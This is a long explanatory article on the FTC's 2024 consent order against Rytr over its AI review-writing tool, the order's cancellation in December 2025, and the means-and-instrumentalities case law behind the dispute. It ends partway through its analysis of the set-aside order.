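# The FTC's reversal of the Rytr consent order and its decision not to write AI rules

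## The FTC, Section 5 and consent orders

On 22 December 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection and competition law, cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, a company that sells an AI writing assistant. The assistant could draft customer reviews, and the order had banned Rytr from offering any service that did so. On 27 January 2026, Christopher Mufarrige, director of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, said there was "no appetite for anything AI-related" in the agency's rulemaking, the process by which it adopts generally binding rules.

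The cancellation was the first FTC action to carry out the AI Action Plan, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at Covington. In that plan, released in July 2025, the White House told the FTC to review past orders that might burden AI. The commissioners who vote on how to interpret the law have changed since the Rytr order in 2024, but neither the cancellation nor Mufarrige's remark changed any statute. The law that the FTC applied to Rytr is still in force, and it is mostly the same law that the agency applies to vitamins and used cars.

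### Five seats, two commissioners

Congress created the FTC in 1914. The agency describes its two missions as protecting competition and protecting consumers, and it pursues them across nearly all of commerce, with exceptions for banks, insurers, non-profits, airlines and some others. Staff lawyers investigate companies and draft the cases, but the commissioners vote on whether to accuse a company and whether to accept or cancel a settlement.

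By law, the FTC has five commissioners. The president nominates them and the Senate confirms them for staggered seven-year terms, according to *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026), by the law firm Gibson Dunn. No more than three may belong to the same party, and the president picks the chair. Typically, three have come from the president's party and two from the other, according to the BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC*. A new president can therefore expect to have a friendly majority eventually.

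All five commission seats were filled when the FTC voted on the Rytr case in September 2024. The Democrats were Lina Khan, who was the chair, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The Republicans were Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, whom President Biden had appointed because the limit on members from one party kept Democrats out of those two seats. The commission voted 3–2 to go ahead. Ferguson and Holyoak each wrote a dissent and joined the other's, and both dissented again when the majority made the order final that December, a few weeks before the presidency changed hands.

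A year later the FTC had only two commissioners. President Trump had fired Slaughter and Bedoya in March 2025, and Holyoak had left on 17 November to become Utah's interim US attorney, according to Retail & Consumer Products Law's *FTC Down to Two Commissioners After Former Commissioner Holyoak Leaves* (2025). Mark Meador, a Republican, had taken Khan's seat in April 2025. Ferguson, by then the chair, and Meador voted 2–0 to cancel the order. Of the five commissioners who had voted on Rytr in 2024, only Ferguson was still in office, and he had voted against the order. Two commissioners can act for the agency because the FTC counts its quorum from the members in office, not the five seats.

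Slaughter sued over the firing. The FTC Act allowed a president to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and the Supreme Court had upheld that limit in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*. A federal judge ordered Slaughter's reinstatement, but the Supreme Court put that ruling on hold in September 2025. On 29 June 2026 it ruled 6–3 that the limit violates the Constitution (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026). A president can now dismiss an FTC commissioner for any reason, including disagreement over policy. The case was still pending when Ferguson and Meador carried out a White House instruction in their vote on Rytr, but two of their colleagues had already lost their seats.

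In August 2026 the FTC still listed only Ferguson and Meador as members. In November Trump nominated Mufarrige for one of the open seats, after withdrawing the nomination of David MacNeil, the chief executive of the car-accessory maker WeatherTech. Mufarrige's Senate hearing was on 1 December, and he would be the third Republican on the Commission, as Godoy (2026) reported in *Trump's latest FTC commissioner pick faces senate hearing*. One party may hold at most three seats. Mufarrige, who announced that the FTC had no appetite for AI rules, may therefore soon have a vote on whether to write any.

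### What Section 5 forbids

The Rytr dispute concerns Section 5 of the FTC Act, which outlaws "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". Section 5 also bans "unfair methods of competition", but that covers the agency's antitrust work and played no part in the case. Congress left the wording general, so the FTC and the courts have had to decide case by case which practices are unfair or deceptive.

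For deception the FTC has a settled definition, which it repeats in its overview of its enforcement powers (2025). It has three elements:

1. A company makes a representation, leaves something out, or engages in some practice.
2. The representation, omission or practice is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances.
3. It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does.

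Because a claim need only be likely to mislead, the FTC does not have to find a customer who fell for it or prove that the seller meant to deceive. For example, a restaurant owner who posts a glowing review of the restaurant under an invented name is representing that a real diner enjoyed a real meal. A reasonable reader would believe the post, and people do choose restaurants by their reviews, so all three elements are present. This is true whether the owner wrote the review or had software draft it.

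Unfairness is a separate violation. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

In its 2024 complaint, the FTC accused Rytr of both unfair and deceptive practices under Section 5. The FTC alleged that Rytr gave subscribers the means to produce false reviews, and that offering such a service at all was unfair. It did not accuse Rytr of posting reviews itself. The commissioners split on whether Section 5 covers a company whose tool other people use to deceive.

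### From investigation to consent order

An FTC consumer case begins with a private investigation. The agency's main tool is the civil investigative demand, which is similar to a subpoena and can compel a company to hand over documents, give testimony and answer written questions. A company that objects can ask the commissioners to narrow or withdraw the demand. If the company refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand.

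If the staff think they have found a violation, they take a draft complaint to the commissioners. A complaint is the agency's formal statement of the facts and violations it alleges. The commissioners may issue one once they have "reason to believe" that a company is breaking or has broken the law, a standard that allows them to make an accusation but falls short of a finding that it is true.

The company can then contest the case. In the FTC's internal process, an administrative law judge holds a hearing similar to a trial and writes an initial decision. Either side can appeal that decision to the commissioners. If the commissioners rule against the company, it can appeal to a federal court of appeals and then ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. The FTC can also skip its internal process and ask a federal district court for an injunction.

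The company can instead settle by signing an agreement in which it accepts a binding order, admits no liability and gives up its right to have a court review the result. FTC staff and the company usually work out the text of the complaint and the order before the FTC publishes either, so the FTC could announce its complaint against Rytr and the settlement on the same day, 25 September 2024. The case was one of five in a sweep called Operation AI Comply, which targeted companies that used "AI hype" or sold AI technology that others could use to deceive (FTC, 2024).

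The FTC puts a proposed settlement of this kind on the public record for comment, normally for thirty days, and the commissioners then vote again on whether to make it final. The advertising watchdog Truth in Advertising submitted a comment on the Rytr settlement on 4 November 2024, according to its case page, *Rytr*. The commissioners issued the final order on 16 December, and the FTC announced it two days later. The order's central ban was to last twenty years.

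A company that violates a final consent order can face a civil penalty, whereas a first violation of Section 5 does not by itself expose it to one. *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025), in the online federal regulations, sets the current maximum at $53,088 per violation. Agencies ordinarily raise these amounts every year for inflation, but the White House budget office called off the 2026 increase in a memo, *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, because a lapse in government funding had left it without the price data for October 2025.

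The legal note *Show Me the Money*, on Mondaq, explains that each violation counts as a separate offence, and that if a company continues to disobey, each day counts as one. A company that kept a banned product on sale for thirty days would face a maximum penalty of about $1.6 million on the daily count alone. The FTC has to sue to obtain a penalty, and a federal district court decides the amount.

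### Why no court tested the theory, and why firms read the order anyway

A judge does not have to decide whether the FTC has read Section 5 correctly at any point in this sequence. The commissioners need only have reason to believe that the company broke the law, the company has waived judicial review, and members of the public may comment but cannot appeal. Even a later suit over a breach is about whether the company did what the order forbade, because the company has already given up the chance to contest the order's validity.

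Both Rytr decisions therefore carry less legal weight than their official form suggests. In 2024 three commissioners took the view that the facts alleged in the complaint amounted to a violation, and two commissioners disagreed in the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*. Both groups cited court decisions in other cases, but no court has ruled on this one, and one is unlikely to, because Rytr agreed to both the original order and its cancellation, which left no party with a reason to sue.

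A consent order also binds only the company that signed it. The FTC can seek civil penalties from outsiders who do what it has already condemned in someone else's case, but only if it reached its conclusion in a contested proceeding and the outsider actually knew that the practice was unlawful. A consent order is a settlement, so it doesn't meet the first condition. A rival of Rytr's that launched an identical review tool in January 2025 would not have violated the Rytr order, and the FTC would have had to build a new case against it.

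Such a rival would still have been rash to ignore the order. It showed what a majority of the Commission thought Section 5 prohibited, which facts had been enough to trigger a case and what terms a company in the same position could expect. Because the statute is so general and few cases reach judgment, an order like this is some of the best evidence of what the agency will do next. Law firms treat it that way when they write to clients, and they did so both when the Rytr order was issued and when it was vacated. Hogan Lovells lawyers, whom Broadband Breakfast quoted in *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025), saw the cancellation as an early sign of how the agency might change its enforcement against AI products, and inferred that it would want evidence of consumer harm before alleging unfairness. On Inside Privacy, the Covington lawyers read it as a sign that Ferguson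 wants to police AI companies mainly through deception cases, such as those against firms that misrepresent what their AI can do.

These readings are sensible, but they are predictions about what a small number of people will do. A developer who studied the Rytr order in January 2025 and dropped a review-writing feature would have understood the FTC's position correctly. By Christmas the FTC had reversed that position, though no new statute had passed, no court had ruled on the case and the alleged facts had not changed.

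### Chronology

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 September 2024 | The FTC publishes its complaint against Rytr and a proposed settlement, by a vote of 3–2. |
| 16 December 2024 | The FTC issues the final consent order; Ferguson and Holyoak dissent. |
| 23 January 2025 | President Trump signs Executive Order 14179 on AI, which calls for an AI Action Plan. |
| July 2025 | The White House releases the plan, with its instruction to the FTC to review past orders. |
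| 22 December 2025 | Ferguson and Meador set the Rytr order aside, 2–0. |
| 27 January 2026 | Mufarrige says there is "no appetite for anything AI-related" in FTC rulemaking. |

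## What Rytr sold and what the 2024 order banned

Most of what the public knows about Rytr's review tool comes from the FTC's *Complaint*, a five-page document with four sample reviews and some usage counts from Rytr's records. Because Rytr settled, the FTC did not have to prove its allegations. The two dissenting commissioners disputed what the usage counts proved, but not the counts themselves.

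### One subscription, 43 functions

Customers on Rytr's website pick a kind of document and fill in a short form, and generative AI writes the text. Rytr calls each kind a "use case", and the FTC counted 43 of them in its complaint, including emails, blog posts, product descriptions, story plots and Google search ads. Rytr added the "Testimonial & Review" use case in April 2021.

Customers could not buy the review tool separately. Free and paying users had access to all 43 functions, and the plans differed mainly in how much text they allowed. One plan cost $9 a month or $90 a year and allowed 100,000 characters of output a month, enough for about 400 short reviews. Another cost $29 a month or $290 a year and allowed unlimited output. Rytr's revenue from the whole service was $3.8 million between June 2022 and May 2023. The FTC did not say how much of it came from people who subscribed to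 write reviews.

Truth in Advertising (2024) argued in its comment on the settlement that consumers have no economic reason to buy a tool for writing their own honest reviews, and that Rytr appeared to market its tool to companies, marketers and entrepreneurs. The marketing is useful evidence of who the customers were, but the argument about incentives is weaker because a subscriber already paying for help with emails could draft an honest review at no extra cost.

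### From four words to a finished review

To get a review, a user went through these steps:

1. Choose the language of the review.
2. Choose a tone, such as "formal", "critical", "convincing", "worried" or "funny".
3. Type in keywords, phrases or a title. The FTC's examples show two fields, "Name" and "Review Title".
4. Choose a level of creativity, with settings that included "none", "medium" and "max".
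5. Choose whether to receive one, two or three drafts.

Rytr then displayed the text, which the user could copy and paste into a review site. The tool did not post anything itself, and it did not require the user to have bought the product or to describe what using it was like.

In one session, a user entered "this product" as the name and "dog shampoo" as the title. From those four words, the tool produced a 47-word review in the voice of a "thrilled" dog owner. The narrator claimed that the dog smelled better than ever, shed less and had a shinier coat, and said that the shampoo was easy to use, smelled nice and was something everyone should try.

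The user had supplied only the fact that the product was a dog shampoo, and the tool made up every other detail. Some of these details, such as the dog's sex, are harmless because they wouldn't affect anyone's decision to buy the shampoo. But a dog owner might well buy it because of the claim that it reduces shedding, which makes that claim material under the FTC's deception test. The tool had no information about this particular shampoo, so the claim could only have been right by luck. The FTC did not report which tone the user had chosen, so some of the enthusiasm may have come from that choice.

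The other samples are similar. A user pasted the name of a replica Gucci canvas bag into both fields, and the tool wrote that the bag held eight litres and had a hard-shell exterior, which is unusual for canvas. Another user asked for a review of a roofing contractor and got a story about a company that handled all the insurance paperwork. A third entered "called them for roof inspection". The draft didn't mention an inspection and was in the voice of a professional roofer who had used the company for over two years, so a customer who really had called for an inspection could not honestly have posted it.

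All four samples start from very little input, which limits what they can show. Consumer Reports (2024), the non-profit product-testing organisation, told the FTC that Rytr's system did not let customers add their own details. That is an overstatement, because the FTC itself said users could enter keywords and phrases. A real customer could have typed "less shedding, strong smell, bottle leaks", but the FTC did not show what the tool produced from input like that. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the invented detail was due to the tool's design and how much to users entering so little.

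Consumer Reports had better evidence in an archived page of Rytr's website from May 2022. On that page, Rytr advertised "candid testimonials and reviews" in "four easy steps": select a language, select a tone, choose the review function and add input. The steps did not include checking or editing the draft.

### How many reviews subscribers generated

Rytr did not limit how many reviews a subscriber on the unlimited plan could generate. According to the FTC, 24 subscribers had each generated over 10,000 reviews since the tool's launch, 114 had generated over 1,000, and 630 had generated over 100.

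The FTC gave no total, but these counts imply a minimum, which depends on whether the groups overlap. They probably do, since anyone who generated over 10,000 reviews also generated over 1,000 and over 100. If so, the 114 include the 24 and 90 others, and the 630 include the 114 and 516 others.

| Reviews per subscriber | Minimum if the groups overlap | Minimum if the groups are separate |
|---|---|---|
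| Over 10,000 | 24 × 10,000 = 240,000 | 24 × 10,000 = 240,000 |
| Over 1,000 | 90 × 1,000 = 90,000 | 114 × 1,000 = 114,000 |
| Over 100 | 516 × 100 = 51,600 | 630 × 100 = 63,000 |
| **Total** | **381,600** | **417,000** |

The true number must be higher, because the table counts every subscriber at the minimum for their group. The FTC gave individual figures for two of the heaviest users. One generated over 39,200 reviews of "replica" designer handbags and watches in December 2022 alone, and the other generated over 83,000 for packing and moving services. Using these figures for the two users raises the totals to 483,800 and 519,200.

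The subscriber, who may have been a replica seller, averaged one review every 68 seconds, day and night, for a month. A single request could return three drafts, so if Rytr's records count each draft as a review, the subscriber needed only about 13,000 requests. Even so, there were far more reviews than replica handbags any one person would own.

The FTC also described a subscriber who generated hundreds of reviews for garage door repair companies in 13 cities, including Beverly Hills and Paramus, and hundreds more for generic inputs such as "this garage door specialist". Another subscriber signed up with a business email address and generated thousands of reviews for a business of the same name. Of the FTC's examples, this one comes closest to showing a company generating reviews of itself.

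Commissioner Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, objected that the complaint mostly left out over what period subscribers generated the drafts. This criticism is fair for the 630 subscribers with over 100 reviews, who might have spread them over months or years. It is much weaker for the 24 at the top, because 10,000 reviews would average about eight a day even if they had used the tool from April 2021 until the FTC announced the case in September 2024.

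The counts do not show what typical users did. The FTC did not say how many people had used the tool only a few times. Rytr claimed on its website that more than eight million content writers trusted it. Although that advertising figure probably includes many free accounts, 630 heavy users are a very small group by comparison.

### Two counts and no published review

The FTC charged Rytr with deception in Count I of its complaint, "Means and Instrumentalities to Deceive", and with unfairness in Count II, "Unfair Practices". In Count II, it alleged that Rytr had intended its service to generate unlimited review content quickly, and that this had injured consumers or was likely to.

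The FTC did not allege that anyone had posted any of the drafts. It alleged that the reviews would almost certainly be false for users who copied and published them online. Commissioner Ferguson (2024) wrote in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that the FTC had not identified one Rytr-generated review "published anywhere by anyone". Holyoak added that the FTC had not alleged that Rytr tracked or knew what users did with their drafts.

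The complaint includes no results from a search for the drafts on review sites. This is a real gap in the case, because the FTC quoted several drafts word for word and its staff could have searched for that text. Still, it is hard to think of an honest reason for one person to draft 83,000 reviews of moving services. Holyoak nearly conceded this in a footnote, writing that the high-volume drafts "seem likely to have been fake if used". She and the majority disagreed over whether the FTC could act on that likelihood without evidence that a draft had reached a consumer.

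The other four cases in Operation AI Comply did not raise this problem, because the FTC accused those companies of misleading their own customers. The companies were DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", and three sellers of online-storefront schemes. All five commissioners voted for each case.

### What the order banned

Rytr had already stopped offering the review tool when Holyoak checked its website the day before the FTC announced the settlement. The order therefore served to keep Rytr from bringing the tool back or selling a replacement. It did not require Rytr to pay anything.

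The FTC's *Decision and Order* barred Rytr from advertising, marketing, promoting, offering for sale, or selling a review or testimonial generation service. It defined this as any service "dedicated to or advertised, promoted, or offered as generating" customer reviews or testimonials. The ban also covered Rytr's officers, employees and agents, and anyone working with them who had received notice of the order.

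Many people have described the ban as broader than it was. Parker Poe's client note *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider* (2025) says that Rytr could not offer any AI product "capable of generating" reviews. When the FTC cancelled the order, it too first described the ban as covering "any AI-enabled service generating" reviews, and gave the accurate wording only a page later. Its press release repeated the broader description.

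The difference matters because almost any general writing tool can produce a review. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, pointed out that a user could "just as easily" write a fictitious review with Rytr's email function (SIIA (2024)). If the order had covered every tool that could write a review, Rytr would have had to shut down or severely limit most of its product. As written, the order let Rytr keep selling the email function because it was neither dedicated to reviews nor promoted for them. Rytr would have broken the order only if it had started advertising that function as a way to write testimonials. Truth in Advertising read the order the same way and told the FTC that Rytr's other services, including its ad and caption generators, would be unaffected.

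The FTC (2024) confirmed this reading in its reply to one group of commenters, saying that the ban covered the tool at issue and any others "that Rytr dedicates to, or markets for," generating reviews.

The ban was broad in that it applied to honest reviews as well as fake ones. Rytr could not have sold even a tool that asked customers twenty questions about their experience and turned the answers into a review without adding anything, because the tool would still have been dedicated to generating reviews. Holyoak objected to this part of the order in particular. She argued that even if Rytr had broken the law, the FTC went too far by banning it from providing any review service at all. An order that required Rytr to limit the number of drafts, or to stop adding details that the user had not supplied, would have fit the allegations more closely.

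The rest of the order consisted of duties that the FTC imposes in many settlements:

- **Acknowledgments.** Within ten days Rytr had to send the FTC a sworn acknowledgment of the order and give copies to its officers, managers and relevant staff. It then had to collect signed receipts from them.
- **Reports.** Rytr owed the FTC a sworn compliance report after one year. It also had to give notice within 14 days of a bankruptcy filing, a new contact point or a change in corporate structure that might affect compliance.
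- **Records.** Rytr had to keep accounts, personnel records, complaints and proof of compliance for five years. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment*, the duty to create such records would last for twenty years.
- **Monitoring.** Rytr had ten days to answer a written request for further reports or documents. FTC staff could interview people at the company who agreed to it, and could pose as customers without telling Rytr.

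A later government lawsuit over a violation could restart the order's twenty-year term. SIIA called the term and the record-keeping "onerous" but did not ask the FTC to change them. The one-year report was due on 16 December 2025, six days before the FTC cancelled the order.

### The public comments and the FTC's replies

The FTC's *Rytr LLC; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024), published in the Federal Register, set a deadline of 4 November 2024 for public comments. The FTC sent eight replies, four to supporters of the settlement and four to opponents. The supporters were Consumer Reports, Truth in Advertising, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, and a coalition of the Consumer Federation of America, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and the National Consumers League. The opponents were SIIA, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an anonymous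 commenter, and TechNet, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta.

The opponents worried about precedent. SIIA asked the FTC to withdraw the order and warned of a "chilling effect" on the whole AI industry, though it praised the other four cases in the sweep. According to MediaPost's *FTC Finalizes Settlement With AI Company Rytr*, TechNet argued that the FTC had not accused Rytr of making a misleading statement or of knowing that customers used the tool for fake reviews. TechNet said the same logic would let the FTC act against the makers of word processors.

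Consumer Reports had anticipated the comparison with general-purpose tools. It asked ChatGPT for ten fake five-star reviews of Ruta, a Ukrainian restaurant in Washington, and ChatGPT wrote them, praising particular dishes and the service. This supports SIIA's point that tools not built for reviews can also write fake ones. Consumer Reports still thought the two products should be treated differently, because ChatGPT has countless other uses and its maker would find it much harder to anticipate every abuse. Rytr's tool did one thing, and Rytr could have limited how many reviews a customer generated for the same product.

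Some supporters wanted the FTC to go further. The coalition asked it to make Rytr restrict output when a prompt was clearly an attempt to generate reviews in bulk. The coalition hoped for similar remedies in other cases, as the Consumer Federation of America's *Coalition Submits Comments to FTC On Generative AI Fake Review Case* (2024) explains. The Center for AI and Digital Policy proposed impact assessments of Rytr's AI services and records of its training data. The FTC refused both requests and issued the order unchanged. It considered the existing ban broad enough, and replied that assessments and training-data records would go beyond the scope of the matter.

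The FTC told all four opponents that its complaint and order were "narrowly focused on the facts of the case" and did not mean that every company offering review generation was breaking the law. It cited how little input the tool needed, how much it could produce, and how heavily some subscribers had used it.

That was a meaningful concession to the rest of the industry, but developers could not easily rely on it. The complaint also made the much broader claim that the tool had little or no legitimate use. A company that wanted to sell a lawful review generator in early 2025 could infer that it should ask customers for more than four words and cap the output, but the FTC did not say how many words would be enough or how high the cap could be.

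## When a toolmaker is liable for its users' deception

In Count I of its complaint against Rytr, the FTC relied on a doctrine called means and instrumentalities, under which a company violates Section 5 if it gives other people the means to deceive consumers. Section 5 does not mention the doctrine. Courts developed it in cases about underwear, gambling boards, vacuum cleaners and clocks, often in language much broader than the facts of those cases. In *Waltham Watch Company v. Federal Trade Commission* (1963), the Seventh Circuit condemned anyone who gives other people "the means by which they may mislead the public". Taken literally, those words would make a stationer liable for selling a pen to a forger.

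### From wool labels to a fuel additive

The Winsted Hosiery Company sold underwear to shops in cartons labelled "Natural Wool", "Gray Wool" or "Natural Merino". None of it was all wool, and some contained as little as ten per cent. Winsted argued that the trade understood the labels, so it had not deceived the shops, and that it was not responsible if some shopkeepers then misled the public. Justice Louis Brandeis rejected both arguments in the Supreme Court's *Federal Trade Commission v. Winsted Hosiery Company* (1922). He wrote that the labels were literally false and that their wording, rather than anything the shopkeepers did, was the main cause of the deception. He added that a person who furnishes another "with the means of consummating a fraud" is a wrongdoer. The middleman's knowledge of the truth is therefore no defence. That matters for Rytr, whose subscribers presumably knew that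 their drafts were invented.

Unlike Winsted, which had written the false labels itself, the makers of punchboards made no false claims. A punchboard was a small lottery for a shop counter. A customer paid for a punch, pushed out a slip of paper and read the number on it. A few numbers won goods such as clocks or razors for far less than the normal price, and the rest won nothing. Some boards came with printed instructions, and others had a blank space where the shopkeeper could write his own.

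The FTC treated selling goods by lottery as a violation of Section 5 and pursued the manufacturers who supplied the boards used to run the lotteries. In the Seventh Circuit's *R. B. James and Patrick Zurla v. Federal Trade Commission* (1958), two partners who sold about $500,000 worth of boards a year objected that they took no part in the shops' sales. The court thought that describing this position was enough to refute it. It relied on the FTC's finding that the boards' "primary and usual use" was to sell merchandise, although shops sometimes used them for cash prizes.

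Other appeals courts agreed. In *Consolidated Mfg Co v. Federal Trade Commission* (1952), the Fourth Circuit noted that no judge had taken the opposite view, and endorsed the idea that the FTC must be able to police those who "designedly and deliberately aid and abet" such sales. The FTC sometimes defined the banned product by its design. In *US Printing Novelty Co v. Federal Trade Commission*, a printing company challenged an order that covered boards that "due to their design, are suitable for use" in a lottery.

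These cases don't fit neatly under deception, because customers who bought a punch knew they were gambling. The shop broke the law by running a lottery, not by lying about it. The cases are still the closest precedent for a company like Rytr, which made a tool and told consumers nothing.

The Third Circuit's *Regina Corporation v. Federal Trade Commission* (1963) also involved a false statement. Regina made floor polishers and vacuum cleaners, and it gave retailers "suggested list prices" that it knew most of them did not charge. Retailers printed the list price in newspaper advertisements next to a lower sale price, which made the sale look like a bargain. Regina paid part of the cost of only some of the advertisements, but the court held it liable for all of them and ruled that the FTC did not have to prove intent to deceive. In *Helbros Watch Company, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*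 (1962), a case about inflated price tags on watches, the D.C. Circuit had called the manufacturer's knowledge or intent "immaterial". It added that Helbros did know that discount stores sold the watches far below the price on the tag.

Waltham had supplied only a brand name. It was a Chicago firm that had acquired the name of the famous Massachusetts clockmaker in 1957 and never made a clock. It licensed the name to David Singer, an importer of West German clocks, for fifty cents a clock and at least $50,000 a year. Singer recruited distributors with advertisements for the "Product of WALTHAM WATCH COMPANY since 1850". Waltham had a contractual right to approve his advertising, but its officers received many complaints about misrepresentation and did nothing for months. They cancelled the licence more than two months after the FTC filed its complaint, when Singer was also behind on his royalties.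 The Seventh Circuit held that they could not "sit back and ignore the complaints". The court stressed what the officers knew, but left knowledge out of its statement of the general rule.

The FTC's case against Shell Oil ended in a consent order, so no court reviewed it. Shell supplied a fuel additive called Vektron to Castrol and the maker of Slick 50, both of which sold fuel treatments to motorists. In Shell's test, a car that had run for 5,000 miles on treated fuel gained 32 feet, or two car lengths, when accelerating from 15 to 70 miles an hour. Many of the finished products were supposed to work within a single tank of fuel, which lasts about 300 miles. Both customers paid Shell to test their own products, and according to *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle* (2000), none of those tests had shown a significant gain. Both customers put the 32-foot claim on their packaging.

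The FTC (1999) alleged that Shell had given its customers deceptive promotional material and misled them about test data. In their public statement, Chairman Pitofsky and Commissioners Anthony and Thompson (2000) wrote that a company is liable if it passes on a false representation "with knowledge or reason to expect" that it may deceive consumers. They found the similarities between Shell's material and its customers' advertisements striking. Commissioner Swindle answered that Shell had told its customers to assess their own products, and that Castrol, a sophisticated company, had written its own advertisements. The majority found no clear or conspicuous disclaimer.

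Swindle also distinguished direct liability from aiding and abetting, which explains much of the case law. A company is directly liable for its own false statement even if a middleman delivers it, but a company that helps someone else deceive is at most an aider and abettor, and aiding and abetting requires actual knowledge of the wrong. The false labels and prices in Winsted, Regina and Helbros were the suppliers' own statements, so it makes sense that the courts cared little about what those suppliers knew. Swindle classed the punchboard cases as direct liability too, but that is hard to accept, because a punchboard carries no claim about anything. He doubted that the FTC could pursue aiders and abettors at all after *Central Bank of Denver*, a 1994 Supreme Court decision on securities fraud. He also hoped the agency would not extend the doctrine to testing laboratories and ingredient suppliers.

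### Ferguson's dissent: pencils, Betamax and file sharing

Ferguson built on Swindle's distinction in 2024. The FTC did not accuse Rytr of making a false statement, so Rytr could be liable only for what its users did. Ferguson thought the law on this was muddled, and noted that the FTC had sometimes described the doctrine as direct liability but had told Congress in 2008 that it was a way to "reach secondary actors". He found two traditional kinds of case. In one, the product is itself deceptive or has no purpose except to help someone violate Section 5. In the other, the supplier provides false marketing material that others repeat. He thought Rytr's tool fit neither kind because, although a business could use it to write a false review, a consumer could use it to draft an honest one.

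His main objection was that the majority had condemned a tool because someone could misuse it. He wrote that people could also misuse pencils, paper, printers, smartphones, word processors, typewriters and billboards, and that the majority's theory would make the makers of all of them liable. Consumer Reports replied that the FTC's case depended on the tool's design, rather than on what a user could do with it, because the design made deception overwhelmingly likely even for customers who used the tool as intended.

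Consumer Reports has the stronger argument. Rytr's tool made up a detail, a dog with a shinier coat, while a pencil adds nothing to what its owner wants to write. Pencils also have obvious legitimate uses, but the FTC had alleged that Rytr's tool had "no or de minimis legitimate use". The comparison with pencils is fair only if that allegation was wrong, as Ferguson believed.

Ferguson also borrowed from copyright law. In *Sony v. Universal City Studios* (1984), film studios tried to hold the maker of Betamax video recorders liable for customers who taped television programmes. The Supreme Court refused because the recorders were capable of "substantial noninfringing uses". Patent law similarly allows a company to sell an ordinary part that a customer could use to infringe a patent. The *Sony* test helps Rytr because it depends on what a product can do, not on what most people do with it.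 But the facts of the case help Rytr less, because the Court found that people mainly used Betamax to record a programme and watch it later, which it held was lawful. Rytr's critics think people mainly used its review tool for fraud.

In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Supreme Court held that distributors of file-sharing software could be liable, even though the software had lawful uses, because they had distributed it to promote infringement. Ferguson cited the case to show that the law requires a guilty state of mind to punish someone for selling a product with both good and bad uses. Truth in Advertising pointed out that Rytr marketed to companies. This is some evidence of Rytr's purpose, because businesses have fewer honest reasons than customers to write customer reviews. But selling businesses a review tool is not the same as urging them to post fake reviews, and neither consumer group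 produced an advertisement in which Rytr did that.

On 25 March 2026, three months after the FTC cancelled the Rytr order, the Supreme Court narrowed copyright liability further. It ruled unanimously in *Cox v. Sony Music* that an internet provider was not liable for subscribers who shared pirated music. Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* explains that a provider must have intended its service to be used for infringement, and that knowing about the infringement is not enough. The copyright owner must show that the provider either induced the infringement or "sold a service tailored to infringement". Morgan Lewis' *SCOTUS Limits Contributory Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) describes the ruling as upending decades of lower-court decisions. Justice Sotomayor agreed with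 the result but would have kept other forms of liability, according to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026).

If the same test applied to Section 5, Rytr would have a stronger defence than the one Ferguson gave it. Even a seller that knew about a customer's fake reviews would be liable only if it had encouraged them or tailored its tool to them. The parties would then argue about whether Rytr had tailored its tool to fake reviews, which is close to what Consumer Reports alleged about the tool's design. AI companies are already making similar arguments in copyright cases. Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reported that in August 2026 Disney, Warner Bros. and NBCUniversal urged a California court not to let Midjourney, which makes an AI image generator, use *Cox* to narrow their lawsuit.

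But *Cox* does not govern Section 5, and copyright may not be the best comparison. Brandeis took his remark about furnishing the means of a fraud from the law of unfair competition, including a case about an imitation of Coca-Cola. Trademark law grew out of the same cases and still has an older, potentially broader rule for intermediaries, according to Law360's *Cox, Hikma Rulings Set Stage For Trademark Liability Fights*. Under the Supreme Court's 1982 decision in *Inwood v. Ives*, a manufacturer is liable if it keeps supplying a customer who it "knows or has reason to know" is infringing a trademark. The FTC used almost the same words when it cancelled the Rytr order.

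### Three grounds for liability

In the set-aside order, the FTC recognised "at least three situations" in which a supplier may be liable for means and instrumentalities:

1. **Deceptive material.** The supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material, and they use it to deceive consumers, as in Regina.
2. **An inherently deceptive product.** The supplier provides a product or service that is deceptive in itself. The FTC's example is a punchboard case.
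3. **Knowing supply.** The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the person who receives the product or service will use it to violate Section 5, as in Waltham.

The FTC concluded that the complaint against Rytr fitted none of these and did not identify any other valid use of the doctrine.

### Did Rytr supply deceptive material?

A company is liable for supplying deceptive material only if it provided the deceptive content and others used that content on consumers. The FTC found that the complaint against Rytr failed on both points. It wrote that the complaint did not allege that Rytr itself had created deceptive marketing material, only that customers might have used its tool to do so.

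This is the least convincing part of the order. In the dog shampoo example, the user named a product and the tool supplied the claim that it reduces shedding, much as Regina supplied the false price. Consumer Reports stressed that the tool produced "specific invented anecdotes" unrelated to anything the customer had entered. Truth in Advertising added that, under the FTC's own endorsement guides, a review must come from a real user and reflect that person's honest experience. An invented anecdote fails that standard even if the product works as described.

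A reasonable counterargument is that the user asks for the draft, chooses its tone and decides whether to post it, so the words may be the user's and become a statement to consumers only when the user publishes them. In the order, the FTC treated the text as something customers create, but it did not make this argument.

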